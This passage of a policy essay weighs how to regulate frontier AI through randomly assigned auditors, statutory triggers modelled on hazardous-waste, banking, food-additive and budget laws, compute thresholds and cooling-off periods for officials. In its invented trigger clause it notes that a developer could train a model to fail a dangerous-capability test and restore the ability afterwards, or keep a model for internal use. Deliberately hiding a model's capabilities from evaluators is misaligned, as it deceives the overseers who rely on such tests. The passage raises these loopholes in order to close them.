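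Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed the result in 2015. They argued that Fitch had grown faster in industries that differed in other ways, and that its growth didn't cause the higher ratings. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more accurate for companies that Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, had begun to rate. This suggests that competition can help if the new competitor has a different customer. These studies give good reason to expect trouble when regulators compete for the approval of the companies they regulate, though they don't show that competition always lowers standards.

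Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes, but the worst AI outcomes are too rare to measure. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the yearly chance of such an incident at 0.5 percent and a lax one lets it rise to 2 percent. The strict regulator would have about a 98 percent chance of getting through five years without an incident, and the lax one about 90 percent. After five years without an incident under either regulator, the government would therefore know almost nothing about which one was strict.

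The government would have to judge private regulators by smaller failures and by repeating some of their tests. It would need its own experts and access to the models to do this, and private regulation was supposed to make much of that unnecessary. But it would need fewer experts than an agency that ran every test itself, because it could repeat only a sample, as the Gujarat researchers did with readings.

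A government could take the choice of auditor away from developers and still have auditors compete, but on accuracy instead of leniency. It could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy, and give more assignments to those whose results best matched the back-checks.

Congress came close to trying something similar for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. Negotiators from the two houses replaced the requirement with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted an assignment system. That proposal failed within two years of a financial crisis, so a similar one for AI will also be hard to pass. Its supporters do have one advantage, because few firms yet earn much from auditing frontier AI, whereas the rating agencies already had a profitable business to defend in 2010. Illinois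 could still change how it assigns and pays auditors before its first compulsory audits in 2028.

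## Statutory triggers in place of official discretion

Even an accurate audit achieves little if the official who reads it may choose to do nothing. A statutory trigger removes that choice by requiring a specific legal consequence to follow a stated event or measurement without an official's decision. An example is California's 1976 moratorium on new reactors, which depended on federal approval of a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Triggers also fit Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple rules.

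### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has an indicator, a threshold, someone who measures, a consequence, and a rule about who may waive it. Suppose a law forbids a developer from releasing an AI model if evaluators assigned by the state find that it correctly answers more than 20 percent of a secret set of questions about making nerve agents, unless the governor declares an emergency. The indicator is the model's score, the threshold is 20 percent, and the consequence is the ban on release. A developer that can't get the ban repealed might ask for a threshold of 40 percent, evaluators it already employs, or a broader definition of an emergency.

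Several other legal devices resemble triggers.

| Device | How it works | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stated event or measurement brings a legal consequence | The consequence takes effect once someone reports the measurement |
| Deadline | An official must act by a certain date | Nothing, unless somebody sues |
| Presumption | The law treats one fact as proof of another until someone disproves it | The presumption stands |
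| Hammer clause | A strict default rule applies if the regulator misses a deadline | The default rule takes effect |

A hammer clause is therefore a trigger whose indicator is the regulator's own lateness.

### Hazardous waste: making delay expensive

In the early 1980s American companies could still bury much of their hazardous waste untreated, and Congress was frustrated with how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was dealing with it. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 gave the agency between 24 and 66 months, depending on the waste, to review each listed waste and set treatment standards that companies would have to meet before putting it in the ground. If the EPA missed the deadline for a waste, the law in most cases banned companies from disposing of it on land at all.

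*The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, says that much of the law reads more like an agency's regulations than a statute. Porter (1986), the EPA official responsible for solid waste, counted 72 deadlines in the law, 58 of them within two and a half years. He described the hammers as typically harsher than the agency's normal requirements. He expected the rules to cost industry $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion under the old program, so companies had good reason to resist them.

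The hammers changed what companies could gain from delay. In a hypothetical case, treating a waste costs an industry $10 million a year more than burying it, and a complete ban on burying it would cost $50 million a year more. Under an ordinary deadline, the industry saves $10 million for each year the agency is late in setting a treatment standard, but with a hammer it loses $40 million a year, because the ban applies instead of the cheaper standard. The industry then has a reason to want the standard issued on time, though it may still want a weak one.

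The EPA mostly did what the law required. It issued standards in 1986 for solvents and dioxins, in 1987 for a group of wastes that California had already restricted, and between 1988 and 1990 for the rest, in three batches. The agency signed the last batch on May 8, 1990, the day it was due. It was published on June 1, according to *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, an article on the lawsuit that followed. But the EPA left some wastes in the first two of the three batches under the milder restrictions that the law imposed before the full ban, and did so until 1990.

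Wastes that the EPA listed after 1984 allow a rough comparison, because Congress gave the agency six months to set a standard for each but attached no automatic ban to that deadline. According to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed the deadline, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The EPA settled by agreeing to a new schedule and issued four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. So within a single program, the agency roughly kept the deadlines backed by an automatic ban and missed the others. The threat of a ban may not explain the whole difference, because six months was far less time than Congress had allowed for the older wastes.

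A hammer also can't guarantee a good standard. In the *Chemical Waste Management* case, a court held that some of the 1990 standards were too weak. Some waste counts as hazardous because of a single property, such as being flammable, and the court ruled that companies must also treat any other dangerous substances in it. Congress relaxed that ruling for some wastewater in 1996.

The law allowed only narrow waivers. The EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and could give individual applicants a one-year extension, renewable once. Companies with a real problem could therefore ask the EPA for more time instead of going to Congress.

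### Banks: an indicator that moves too late

In 1991, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed while their supervisors hesitated, Congress gave bank supervisors a set of triggers called prompt corrective action. The triggers depend on a bank's capital, which is roughly the money its owners lose before its depositors lose any. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the capital categories as they stood that year. Total and Tier 1 capital are percentages of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. Tier 1 is the most dependable kind of capital, mainly shareholders' equity, and the leverage ratio compares it with unweighted assets.

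| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Few restrictions |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must carry out a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisor may order changes such as new managers |
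| Critically undercapitalized | n/a | n/a | n/a | Supervisor must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank falls into the last category if its tangible equity is 2 percent of total assets or less. Otherwise, its worst ratio determines its category. A bank with 9 percent total capital, 6 percent Tier 1 capital and 3.5 percent leverage is undercapitalized.

The triggers got their first serious test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were about the same as at the 25 banks that failed without setting off any trigger. Only 30 of the 569 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

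Capital was a poor indicator because it falls late. A bank makes bad loans, then its borrowers stop paying, and its capital shrinks only when it records the losses. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters before failing. Supervisors had usually noticed the trouble much earlier. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. GAO found that bad loans and cash shortages were good predictors of failure. But supervisors did not have to act on those problems, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or did so only in the final days.

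GAO had told Congress about this weakness earlier in 1991, before the law passed. Its *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe banking practices, because regulators had been responding to falling capital instead of its causes. Congress required supervisors to respond to low capital but left them much more discretion over other problems.

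The triggers may still have helped. They applied to banks already in trouble, so a high failure rate among those banks is unsurprising. Other banks may have raised capital to avoid setting off the triggers, and regulators told GAO that the triggers made closures more orderly. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, found that supervisors had applied the rules appropriately. It instead blamed the rules' reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

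Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever leaving the top capital category. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. The capital rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital calculation. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

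Criticism of an indicator can also help an industry that wants weaker rules. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported that bankers cited the 2011 findings to support their complaint that regulators cared too much about capital. The bankers were right that capital was a late signal, but GAO had recommended adding triggers. AI developers can likewise point out real flaws in any test of a model's capabilities, and legislators should ask whether they are proposing a better test or no test at all.

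### The Delaney Clause: no room for judgment

Supervisors could decide how to treat a bank that was failing but still had enough capital. The Delaney Clause, which dates to 1958 (DLA Piper, *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause*, 2025), gives regulators much less discretion. It forbids the FDA from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, and Congress extended it to colorings in 1960. The clause sets a threshold of zero, which the FDA may not waive.

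The FDA tried to soften the clause in the 1980s by approving dyes whose cancer risk it considered trivial. A federal appeals court stopped it in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another court applied the same reasoning to pesticide residues in processed food, which put many common pesticides at risk. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and held them instead to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which also covers dangers other than cancer and gives children extra protection. Nobody in either house voted against the change. Congress had already blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after a public outcry. Later research suggested that the tumors saccharin caused in rats did not indicate a danger to people.

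Congress left the clause in force for other additives, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food and swallowed medicines. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA conceded that the dye meets the general safety standard. High doses cause thyroid tumors in male rats through a hormonal process to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Rats showed no harmful thyroid effects at a dose more than a hundred times the FDA's highest estimate of human exposure. The agency concluded that the law still required the ban. Manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 18, 2028 to remove it from medicines.

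A statutory trigger needs a deadline as well as a threshold. The Delaney Clause specified what the FDA must do about a carcinogen but not when, so the agency could avoid acting by not reopening the question. In 1990 the FDA ended approval of the dye Red No. 3 for cosmetics because it had been linked to tumors, but it left the approval for food in place for another 35 years. It acted only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned it in 2022.

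A threshold of zero also becomes stricter as measurement improves. Chemists can now detect traces of carcinogens that they would have missed in 1958. A law banning AI models that can give any help with a biological weapon would have the same problem, because a thorough enough test would show that almost every capable model can give some. Developers would then have a good argument for repealing the law.

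### Triggers that Congress disarmed

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, or exceeded it by more than $10 billion in years after 1986, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, half from defense and half from other programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists many exemptions, including Social Security and food stamps, which meant deeper cuts for everything else.

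The act first failed over who measured the cuts. It had the comptroller general certify their size, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer of the legislature could not direct the president in this way. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office. The same law raised the deficit limit for 1989 from $72 billion to $136 billion and postponed the balanced-budget deadline to 1993. Officials could also manipulate the forecast, which was made each August, by delaying some spending until afterwards or selling assets to improve a single year's figures.

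*Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) records three rounds of cuts under these limits. Congress let the $11.7 billion of cuts for 1986 stand. It replaced the $20 billion of cuts for 1988 after two months, and reduced those for 1990 from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. In those three years the deficit exceeded its limit by about $60 billion on average. For 1991 the act would have cut every program it didn't protect by roughly a third. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year, $500 billion deficit reduction plan, and Congress replaced the limits with other controls.

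Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, later said the aim had always been to force a compromise by threatening cuts. The 1990 plan is some evidence that the threat worked, though large deficits might have led to a plan anyway.

Medicare's physician-payment formula was less successful. Congress created it in 1997 to hold spending on doctors' services to a target. When spending exceeded the target, the formula cut the fee for every service in later years. It cut fees by 4.8 percent in 2002, and Congress never let another cut stand. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 laws that overrode the formula between 2003 and April 2014. Two of these laws lasted a month each, and Congress passed five to cover 2010.

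The overrides made the next cut larger. From late 2006, each one required Medicare to calculate the following year's fees as if the override had never happened. This made overrides look cheaper, because budget forecasters had to assume that the full cut would come later. If Congress skips a 5 percent cut five years in a row under this rule, the sixth year begins with a cut of about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). The cut scheduled for January 2012 was 27.4 percent, so large that hardly anyone could have wanted it to happen.

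By 2015, the short-term patches had cost nearly $170 billion, according to House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015). Congress abolished the formula that year and wrote fixed fee changes into law, as the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR* explains.

In 2010 Congress also tried handing decisions about Medicare savings to a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board. Medicare's chief actuary would compare the projected growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the board would propose savings, which would take effect automatically unless Congress found equal savings or ended the process. If the board failed to act, the health secretary would write the proposal. The sponsors hoped appointed members could resist lobbyists.

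The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) describes how Congress tried to limit its own power to interfere with the board. The law allowed a fast-track resolution to end the board's process, but only if a member introduced it by February 1, 2017. Senators would need 60 votes to waive the limits on changing the board's proposals. Congress could still repeal the board through ordinary legislation. The House suspended its own fast-track rules for the board at the start of three successive Congresses. Spending growth stayed below the target, so no president nominated any members. In 2017 the actuary projected that the trigger would be met in 2021, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

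AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes opposition from the medical community as almost universal. The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the repeal in *Final Government Funding Bill Includes Several ASA Priorities* (2018) and complained that the cuts would have fallen disproportionately on physicians. That was partly because the board could not ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, so it would have had to find most of its savings in what Medicare paid doctors, insurers and drug companies. Early forecasts put the savings at about $60 a year per patient, too little to give most patients a reason to defend the board.

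### Why the hazardous-waste hammers survived

The outcomes seem to have depended on how people could avoid the consequence, and on who would have suffered from it.

| Trigger | Easiest way to avoid the consequence | Who would have borne it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-waste hammers | The EPA issues a standard | Companies that buried waste | Standards mostly on time |
| Deficit limits | Congress changes the limits | Most unprotected programs | Replaced in 1990 |
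| Physician-payment formula | Congress passes an override | Every doctor paid by Medicare | 17 overrides, then repeal |
| Medicare payment board | Congress abolishes the board | Doctors, insurers, drug companies | Repealed before it ever acted |

A company that feared the land ban could avoid it by helping the EPA finish its work, as Congress wanted. But a doctor who feared a fee cut could not prevent it by ordering fewer tests, because she would lose income without noticeably changing national spending. This is Olson's problem of collective action again, and it left lobbying as doctors' only realistic defense.

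The hammers also had organized supporters. Companies that treated hazardous waste stood to gain customers from strict rules, and their trade association went to court when it thought the EPA's standards were too weak. Nobody had a comparable business interest in cutting doctors' fees.

Triggers were also harder to keep in place when they came due repeatedly. Each hazardous-waste hammer had to survive only until one date, and all the dates for the original wastes had passed within six years. But the physician formula came due every year, and each override increased the pressure for another. Lastly, Congress meant the hammers to restrain an agency and the budget triggers to restrain Congress itself, which could always reverse its decision.

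Four cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a designer should let companies avoid the penalty by doing what the law calls for, and should keep the penalty small enough that legislators would let it take effect.

### Computing power as an indicator

The best-known triggers in AI law use the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to deserve the label. The Commission then decides, so some official discretion remains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, allow no such exception, and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues.

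Training compute has advantages as a statutory trigger. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, so a regulator can act before a model exists. Compute is also expensive, so a trigger based on it spares small firms. The most capable models have usually needed a great deal of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but advises against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

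The trouble is that a fixed threshold covers less over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halves every *h* months, a model that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

after *t* months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated *h* at about 8 months from models released between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At 8 months, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using only 10²⁵, and the new model would escape the California and New York definitions entirely.

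The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests. Models like R1 also do better when they reason for longer before answering, and none of the three laws counts the computing a model uses after training.

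The largest developers keep increasing their training runs, so the thresholds will still cover their main models but may miss dangerous models from smaller companies. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as capable of it in 2028, when a much smaller company may be able to train an equally capable one. Defenses may have improved by then, but a legislator shouldn't assume so.

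The EU planned for this better than the American states. The Commission can change the threshold itself and can designate a model below it. California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In all three places, developers count their own computing operations.

The most fragile AI threshold was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

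### Deadlines that favor delay

The EU's AI Act also set August 2, 2026 as the date when most of its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would begin. European standards bodies fell behind in writing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. Most of them now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices begin on August 2, 2028. But the same law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

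Companies had a fair complaint, since complying without the standards, which the act allowed, would have meant guessing what regulators would accept. Even so, the incentive was the opposite of the one in the hazardous-waste law. Under that law, companies lost the right to bury their waste when the EPA was late. Companies got 16 more months without the AI act's duties when Europe's standards bodies were late. This rewarded delay, even if none of the companies' experts on those bodies was stalling.

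A statutory hammer would have set a default rule to take effect if the standards were late. Legislators would probably have postponed a ban on all high-risk AI, as Congress repeatedly did with Medicare's fee cuts, because employers and hospitals already relied on such systems. A more credible default would have required an outside assessment of every new high-risk system until the standards were ready. Companies would have disliked the expense enough to want the standards finished, and legislators could have tolerated the requirement.

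Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, had only a starting date, February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the act with the weaker law based on notices, so the original never applied to anyone. Companies can use a long gap between a law's passage and its start to prepare, but also to lobby for a later date.

Voluntary triggers are even easier to remove. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company chose the indicators and thresholds, measured the results, and could waive them. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

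This is a serious reason, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Competition makes pausing harder, but it also makes a promise to pause valuable, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition grew. A law that applied to every developer in a market would remove part of the reason for withdrawing it.

### An illustrative trigger clause

The following clause is invented. It combines a hammer with more than one indicator, and takes the measuring away from the developer.

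A statute could require the AI Office to publish, by July 1, 2029, safety standards for releasing any model that could substantially help a person without expert training to make a biological or chemical weapon. If the Office missed that deadline, no developer could release a new covered model until the standards were published, though models released earlier could remain in use. After that, a developer could release a new covered model only if an assigned evaluator found that it met the standards. The statute would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or scoring above 20 percent on the Office's test of dangerous capabilities. The Office would assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on developers, and evaluators would have to send the Office their full findings. The Office could postpone the ban triggered by a missed deadline once, by no more than 90 days, and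 would have to publish its reasons. It could lower a threshold immediately, but could raise one only after publishing its evidence and waiting 12 months.

The ban covers only new models, so legislators wouldn't have to switch off products that people already use. This exemption is also the clause's most obvious loophole. A developer that expected the Office to be late could release as many models as possible in June 2029, including some that weren't ready, and then call each later model an update of an old one. The law would need to define how much a developer may change a model before it counts as new, and developers would lobby over that definition.

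A developer might also never "release" its most dangerous model, and instead use it only inside the company or let a few business partners use it under contract. Treating partner access as a release would close part of this gap, but the clause would still not cover internal use, even though the model could be stolen or cause harm from inside the company.

A developer could also defeat the capability test by training a model to fail the questions, then restoring the ability after the evaluators had left. Evaluators could look for this by retraining a copy of the model, if the law gave them the necessary access and computing power. A small developer that stayed below 10²⁵ operations might avoid the test altogether, because the Office wouldn't know about its model unless someone reported it.

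Lobbyists could also use the hammer to their advantage. With a ban only weeks away, the Office would be under great pressure to publish something, and developers could offer it a finished draft that required very little. The EPA's weak 1990 standards were challenged in court because the statute specified what treatment had to achieve. Paragraph 1 should likewise specify the minimum the standards must contain and give outsiders the right to sue if the standards fall short.

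If all this failed, developers could still ask the legislature for a new date in the spring of 2029, as companies successfully did in Colorado and the EU. Voters could make that harder by passing the clause as an initiative that limits amendments, but Congress could still pre-empt it.

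## Cooling-off periods for officials

A statutory trigger leaves officials fewer decisions, but they still have to write the safety standards, assign the evaluators and decide whether a changed model counts as new. AI developers would like to hire many of the people who can do this work well. A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying or working for certain employers for a time after they leave office, to limit the harm from people moving between government and industry.

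### What a cooling-off period can reach

The revolving door could bias regulation in three ways. An official may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there. A former official may get meetings and favors from old colleagues that nobody else could get. And an official who came from the industry may sincerely see problems the way the industry does.

Cooling-off periods most directly limit privileged access, because they keep former officials away from their old colleagues for a while. They reduce leniency among serving officials only by making a later industry job less valuable. If a developer pays $300,000 a year more than the government, and an official expects to work for the developer for ten years, a one-year ban costs her $300,000 out of $3 million. She still has most of her incentive to please the developer while in office.

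A cooling-off period does almost nothing about officials who already share the industry's outlook, since they need no reward to favor it. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) on staff who review company filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reviewers who came from industry lost their old professional loyalties as they spent more years in government. This is a reason to restrict what officials work on when they first arrive. US ethics rules generally keep a new official out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, but Kubic and his co-authors warn that loyalties can extend beyond such direct ties and last longer than a year.

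### American rules and a stricter French one

US federal law has several restrictions, and most of them forbid contacts, not jobs.

| Former official | Length of ban | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive-branch employee | Permanent | Representing others before the government on a specific case or contract the employee worked on personally and substantially |
| Senior executive-branch official | One year | Contacting the former agency to influence it on any matter |
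| Very senior official, such as a cabinet secretary | Two years | The same, plus contacting top officials in other agencies |
| Senator | Two years | Lobbying Congress |
| House member | One year | Lobbying Congress |
| Senior congressional staff | One year | Lobbying the former office (House) or the whole chamber (Senate) |

In the executive branch, whether an official counts as "senior" usually depends on base pay, and the threshold was $172,400 in 2021. Under the one-year ban, a senior SEC attorney who joins a law firm may not write to the agency for a client or sit in a meeting with its staff. But she may tell her colleagues what to write and how to run the meeting, and she may discuss SEC business with members of Congress herself (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, *Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023). When the SEC's enforcement chief Robert Khuzami joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in 2013,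 POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still give this kind of advice during his cooling-off year.

Presidents have added restrictions by executive order. President Trump lengthened the cooling-off periods for some appointees in his first term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, but revoked the order just before he left office. President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge restricted some behind-the-scenes advice by barring senior appointees for a year from helping others make lobbying contacts that the appointees could not make themselves. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. A cooling-off period therefore has to be in a statute if it is meant to outlast one administration.

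France's rule is much stricter. An official who supervised a company, signed contracts with it or advised the government on its dealings may not work for it, advise it or invest in it for three years. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. Since the ban covers advice, a former official can't avoid it by staying out of meetings. But the ban applies only to companies the official dealt with, so she can still use her expertise elsewhere.

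### What a connection is worth

The best evidence on privileged access concerns congressional aides who became lobbyists. Former aides might earn more than other lobbyists because they are more able or know more about legislation. To separate these advantages from personal connections, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) compares the change in lobbyists' revenue when their old bosses left Congress with the change for lobbyists whose old bosses stayed. It uses reports from 1998 to 2008.

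When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of the senator's former aides fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median aide. The fall was immediate, and revenue was still about 20 percent lower three years later. Former aides to senators on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent. For former aides to House members, the average loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but those whose boss had served on the tax-writing committee lost 35 percent. Clients had evidently been paying for the aides' connections, since the aides still knew how Congress works after their former bosses left.

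The Senate estimate is based on only 88 lobbyists who lost their connection to a senator. It measures the total value of the contracts they worked on, which is more than they earned, and it doesn't show that clients got the laws they wanted.

Short cooling-off periods seem less useful than Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest. They say the periods could be quite useful because connections are perishable, but in their data a connection lost its value when the politician left office, and a senator's term is six years. A lobbyist who waits out a one-year ban may still have several years of access left.

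Companies also hire former officials for what they know. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined 420,153 people in top corporate positions. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years, which they attribute to the regulator's knowledge. An AI developer that hired a former government evaluator might learn how to make its models safer, or only how to pass government evaluations.

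### Leniency in hope of a job

The clearest evidence that officials are lenient toward future employers comes from patent examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than one million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit almost at random, so examiners could not easily pick good applications from firms they liked.

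Patent examiners who later left for a firm granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to that firm. They also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more to other firms in the same ZIP code, which suggests that they were trying to please possible employers in places where they wanted to live. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

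Patent examiners are mostly junior, and their supervisors rarely check their work closely, so leniency may be rarer among officials whose decisions get more attention. Tabakovic and Wollmann say their results don't by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. They also stress that the pattern could arise without an explicit bargain, because a tacit understanding would have the same effect.

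Other officials seem to have been stricter when they had private careers in mind. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) write that a government lawyer who wants a private job might go easy on defendants or might fight hard to show her skill. They traced 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Overall, lawyers who later took private jobs had enforced more aggressively, though there was also some evidence of leniency. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group POGO objected, in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that former SEC employees often contact the agency long before a case reaches litigation. The study could not detect cases that the SEC had quietly dropped.

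*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used published résumés to track moves between bank regulators and private employers, and found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, we would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was weak. A more likely explanation is that strict enforcement makes regulators' expertise more valuable. But the study compares numbers of moves with the general level of enforcement, so it can't show whether a particular examiner favored a particular bank. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between sectors enforced more strictly than those who had not.

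These findings are compatible if officials behave differently when outsiders can see their work. Law firms that might hire an SEC lawyer can see when she handles a public lawsuit badly, but hardly anyone reads a patent examiner's reasons for granting a claim. An AI evaluator who discovered a dangerous flaw in a famous model would impress developers, including the one whose release she delayed. If her findings stayed secret, only that developer would know about them, and it might hold the delay against her. Publishing such findings, with the dangerous details removed, would therefore give evaluators a career reason to be strict.

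### Whether the bans work

In 2007 Congress tightened the cooling-off rules for its senior staff. Lee Drutman and Bruce Cain tested the change by comparing staff departures before and after it. Their abstract, posted on Election Law Blog, reports a measurable drop in the share of former staff who registered as lobbyists within a year, but a much smaller effect on whether they ever became lobbyists. The effect was stronger in the Senate, where the rules were tougher. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the published version (Cain and Drutman, 2014) found that demand for staff outside the ban rose by as much as the share of covered staff becoming lobbyists fell. Lobbying firms may therefore have hired other people with similar connections. The study also relies on registrations, which miss people who advise lobbyists without registering.

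The ban covered staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, or $130,500 when members earned $174,000. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined pay records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that after the reform, salaries clustered just below the threshold, where the ban did not apply.

Federal regulators did the same. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that, in 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the threshold that triggers the executive-branch ban. They estimate that 49 percent of regulators in those agencies responded to the threshold, giving up 7.4 percent of their potential pay to stay under it. In another draft, the figures are 32 percent and 5 percent, so the estimates are sensitive to the method. Clustering was greatest in agencies with broad powers and little supervision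 by elected officials, and many people would design an AI regulator this way.

The SEC provided a useful test because its staff were largely exempt from the ban until 2014. Salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Attorneys just above the threshold, who now faced a cooling-off year, increased their enforcement compared with attorneys just below it. This is the best direct evidence that a cooling-off period can reduce leniency. But by then 94 percent of the attorneys near the threshold were below it. The few who stayed above it may have cared least about a private job, and they might have enforced harder anyway.

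Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict what other policies would do.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of people willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Lengthen it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Lengthening the ban has little effect in the model because the ban is short compared with a career. An official who starts work at 23, leaves after ten years and retires at 65 has 32 years for a private career, so a one-year ban removes about 3 percent of it. She can also avoid the ban by keeping her salary low.

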